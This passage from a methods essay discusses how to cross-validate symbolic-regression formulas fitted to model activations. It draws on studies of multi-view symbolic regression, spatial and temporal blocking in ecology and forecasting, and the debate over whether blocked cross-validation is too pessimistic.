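Refitting also exposes terms that only identify documents. An input that is constant within a document can't explain any variation there, so the fit can't separate its coefficient from c. If the input is nearly constant, its fitted coefficient will vary widely between documents.

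Russeil, de França and colleagues built this kind of refitting into the search in *Multi-View Symbolic Regression* (2024). Their program fits each candidate's constants separately to every dataset, then scores the candidate by the dataset it fits worst. They tested it on three known formulas, mostly with four datasets that each showed only part of the formula's behaviour.

The method recovered the correct form, or came close, in most settings. Searches on a single dataset often returned a formula that was too simple and were less likely to find the right number of constants. However, Russeil and colleagues did not compare their method with one search on all four datasets pooled, the search a researcher with a table of activations would normally run.

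For activations, it would make sense to let c differ between documents while β stays the same. *Class Symbolic Regression* (2023) describes a program that distinguishes shared constants from those specific to one dataset, and points out that separate searches can't do this. According to *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (Russeil, de França and colleagues, 2025), PySR has offered similar searches since version 1.0. That study compared four programs on real data, but it held out a random 20% of the points within each dataset, so its scores don't show how well the formulas would fit a new dataset.

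Testing a formula on a new document takes an extra step because the document's constants are unknown. The researcher can fit c to the first half of the document, leave a gap, and score the formula on the second half.

### How well these splits work

Most of the evidence comes from ecology and forecasting. In the simulation closest to formula search, Roberts and colleagues tried to recover the form of an equation. They generated body masses for 50 imaginary species from a quadratic function of latitude and made the errors more similar in closely related species. They then used several methods to choose among eight polynomials of increasing complexity.

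Random cross-validation was among the worst methods, which found the correct polynomial in 12% to 18% of 100 simulations and more often chose one that was too complex. Blocking by relatedness did much better. A regression that modelled the correlation explicitly did best, finding the correct polynomial 60% of the time, though its error estimates were still too low.

Roberts and colleagues also tested models of where 43 elk chose to go. When every animal contributed positions to both training and test data, the models looked excellent. Holding out whole animals gave lower scores that varied much more between test sets. Holding out animals with separate home ranges did not lower the scores further, which suggests that grouping by individual animal was enough.

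Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) give a much larger example in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to map forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. After filtering, they had 28,225 map squares, each one kilometre wide. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on satellite, climate, soil and terrain data. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km.

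| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Holding out each of 44 regional clusters in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training mean | – | 82 |

(R² here is the squared correlation between prediction and measurement, so it can't be negative.)

Ploton and colleagues also tested single squares after removing all training data within a given distance of each one. R² fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates performed about as well as the full model at every distance. The environmental data could predict a square's location to within about 25 km, so the full model was probably predicting from location, much as a formula can predict from the document a token came from. The residuals from the random test showed no spatial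 correlation, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

Results from forecasting are more mixed. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real time series. They measured the true error on the last 30% of each series. Random cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst on the other 31. Across all 62, the best method was to train on one stretch and test on the next, repeating this at random points in the series. The result for stationary series fits the earlier argument about uncorrelated errors, because these models predicted each value from previous values of the same series. Formulas for activations rarely do this.

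Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018), in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, ran a similar comparison on measurements from sensor networks. Random cross-validation underestimated the error in more than 75% of cases on 17 real datasets, and splitting by blocks of time reduced this tendency. Most differences in accuracy between the leading methods were not statistically significant, so the results favour blocking but don't show which version is best.

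### The case against blocking

Some statisticians think spatial blocking replaces one bias with another. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that blocking tests a model only in places far from its training data. A map also includes many places close to the training data, where predictions are easier. Removing a whole region can also remove its climate and soils from the training data, which forces the model to extrapolate.

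They tested this on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon, using an existing biomass map as the truth. In each run, they drew 500 training squares, fitted a random forest, and compared its estimated error with its true error over the whole map. They did 500 runs for each of three sampling patterns. For the blocked tests, they used Ploton and colleagues' methods with a distance of 350 km.

Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread across the map, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both blocked methods overestimated the error under all three patterns. The 350 km distance was large for this map, since a circle with that radius can cover a quarter of it.

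Wadoux and colleagues conclude that blocking has two incompatible aims, making the test data independent of the training data and avoiding extrapolation. They recommend testing on a probability sample, in which every map square has a known chance of being selected. The average error on such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, whatever the spatial correlation.

Ploton and colleagues partly guarded against extrapolation in their buffered test by using a test square only if its conditions stayed within the range of the training data left after they removed its neighbours. R² still fell almost to zero. The check treats each variable separately, so it can miss unusual combinations, but it makes extrapolation less likely to explain the whole drop.

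Later work supports part of the objection. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reports that several simulation studies have found spatial blocking too pessimistic unless the training data are strongly clustered. One of these is *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), which all four authors from the 2021 paper helped write. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with more sampling patterns and concluded that test points should be as far from the training data as future prediction points will be.

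For activations, this principle again separates new tokens from new documents, as in Rabinowicz and Rosset's analysis. Predicting the remaining tokens of 100 recorded documents is like filling in a well-sampled map, so holding out whole documents would understate accuracy at this task.

A claim that a formula is a general law covers documents the researcher has not recorded. If the researcher draws 100 documents at random from a large collection and holds out a random 20, those 20 are a probability sample of the collection. On average, they are no more unusual than the other documents the formula is meant to cover, so the split adds no artificial extrapolation. This is close to the test Wadoux and colleagues recommend, with documents in place of map squares. The test slightly underestimates what a search on all 100 documents could achieve, because the search used only 60.

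The objection is stronger when there are few groups or when they follow a trend. Holding out one of four templates may remove a whole kind of input from the search. Testing on the last fifth of a long text makes the formula extrapolate to later positions, where activations have a different distribution. Holding out the numbers from 80 to 99 is a harder test than holding out 20 numbers scattered between 0 and 99.

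Extrapolation can still be a fair test of a law. Linnenbrink and colleagues exclude explanatory models from their advice and say these probably need splits that force extrapolation. A correct formula can follow a trend beyond its training data, while a random forest can't. The researcher can therefore report two test scores, one for rows within the range of the search inputs and one for rows outside it. A formula that scores badly only outside that range may be a sound local approximation. If the score also drops sharply within the range, the formula has probably fitted peculiarities of the search documents.
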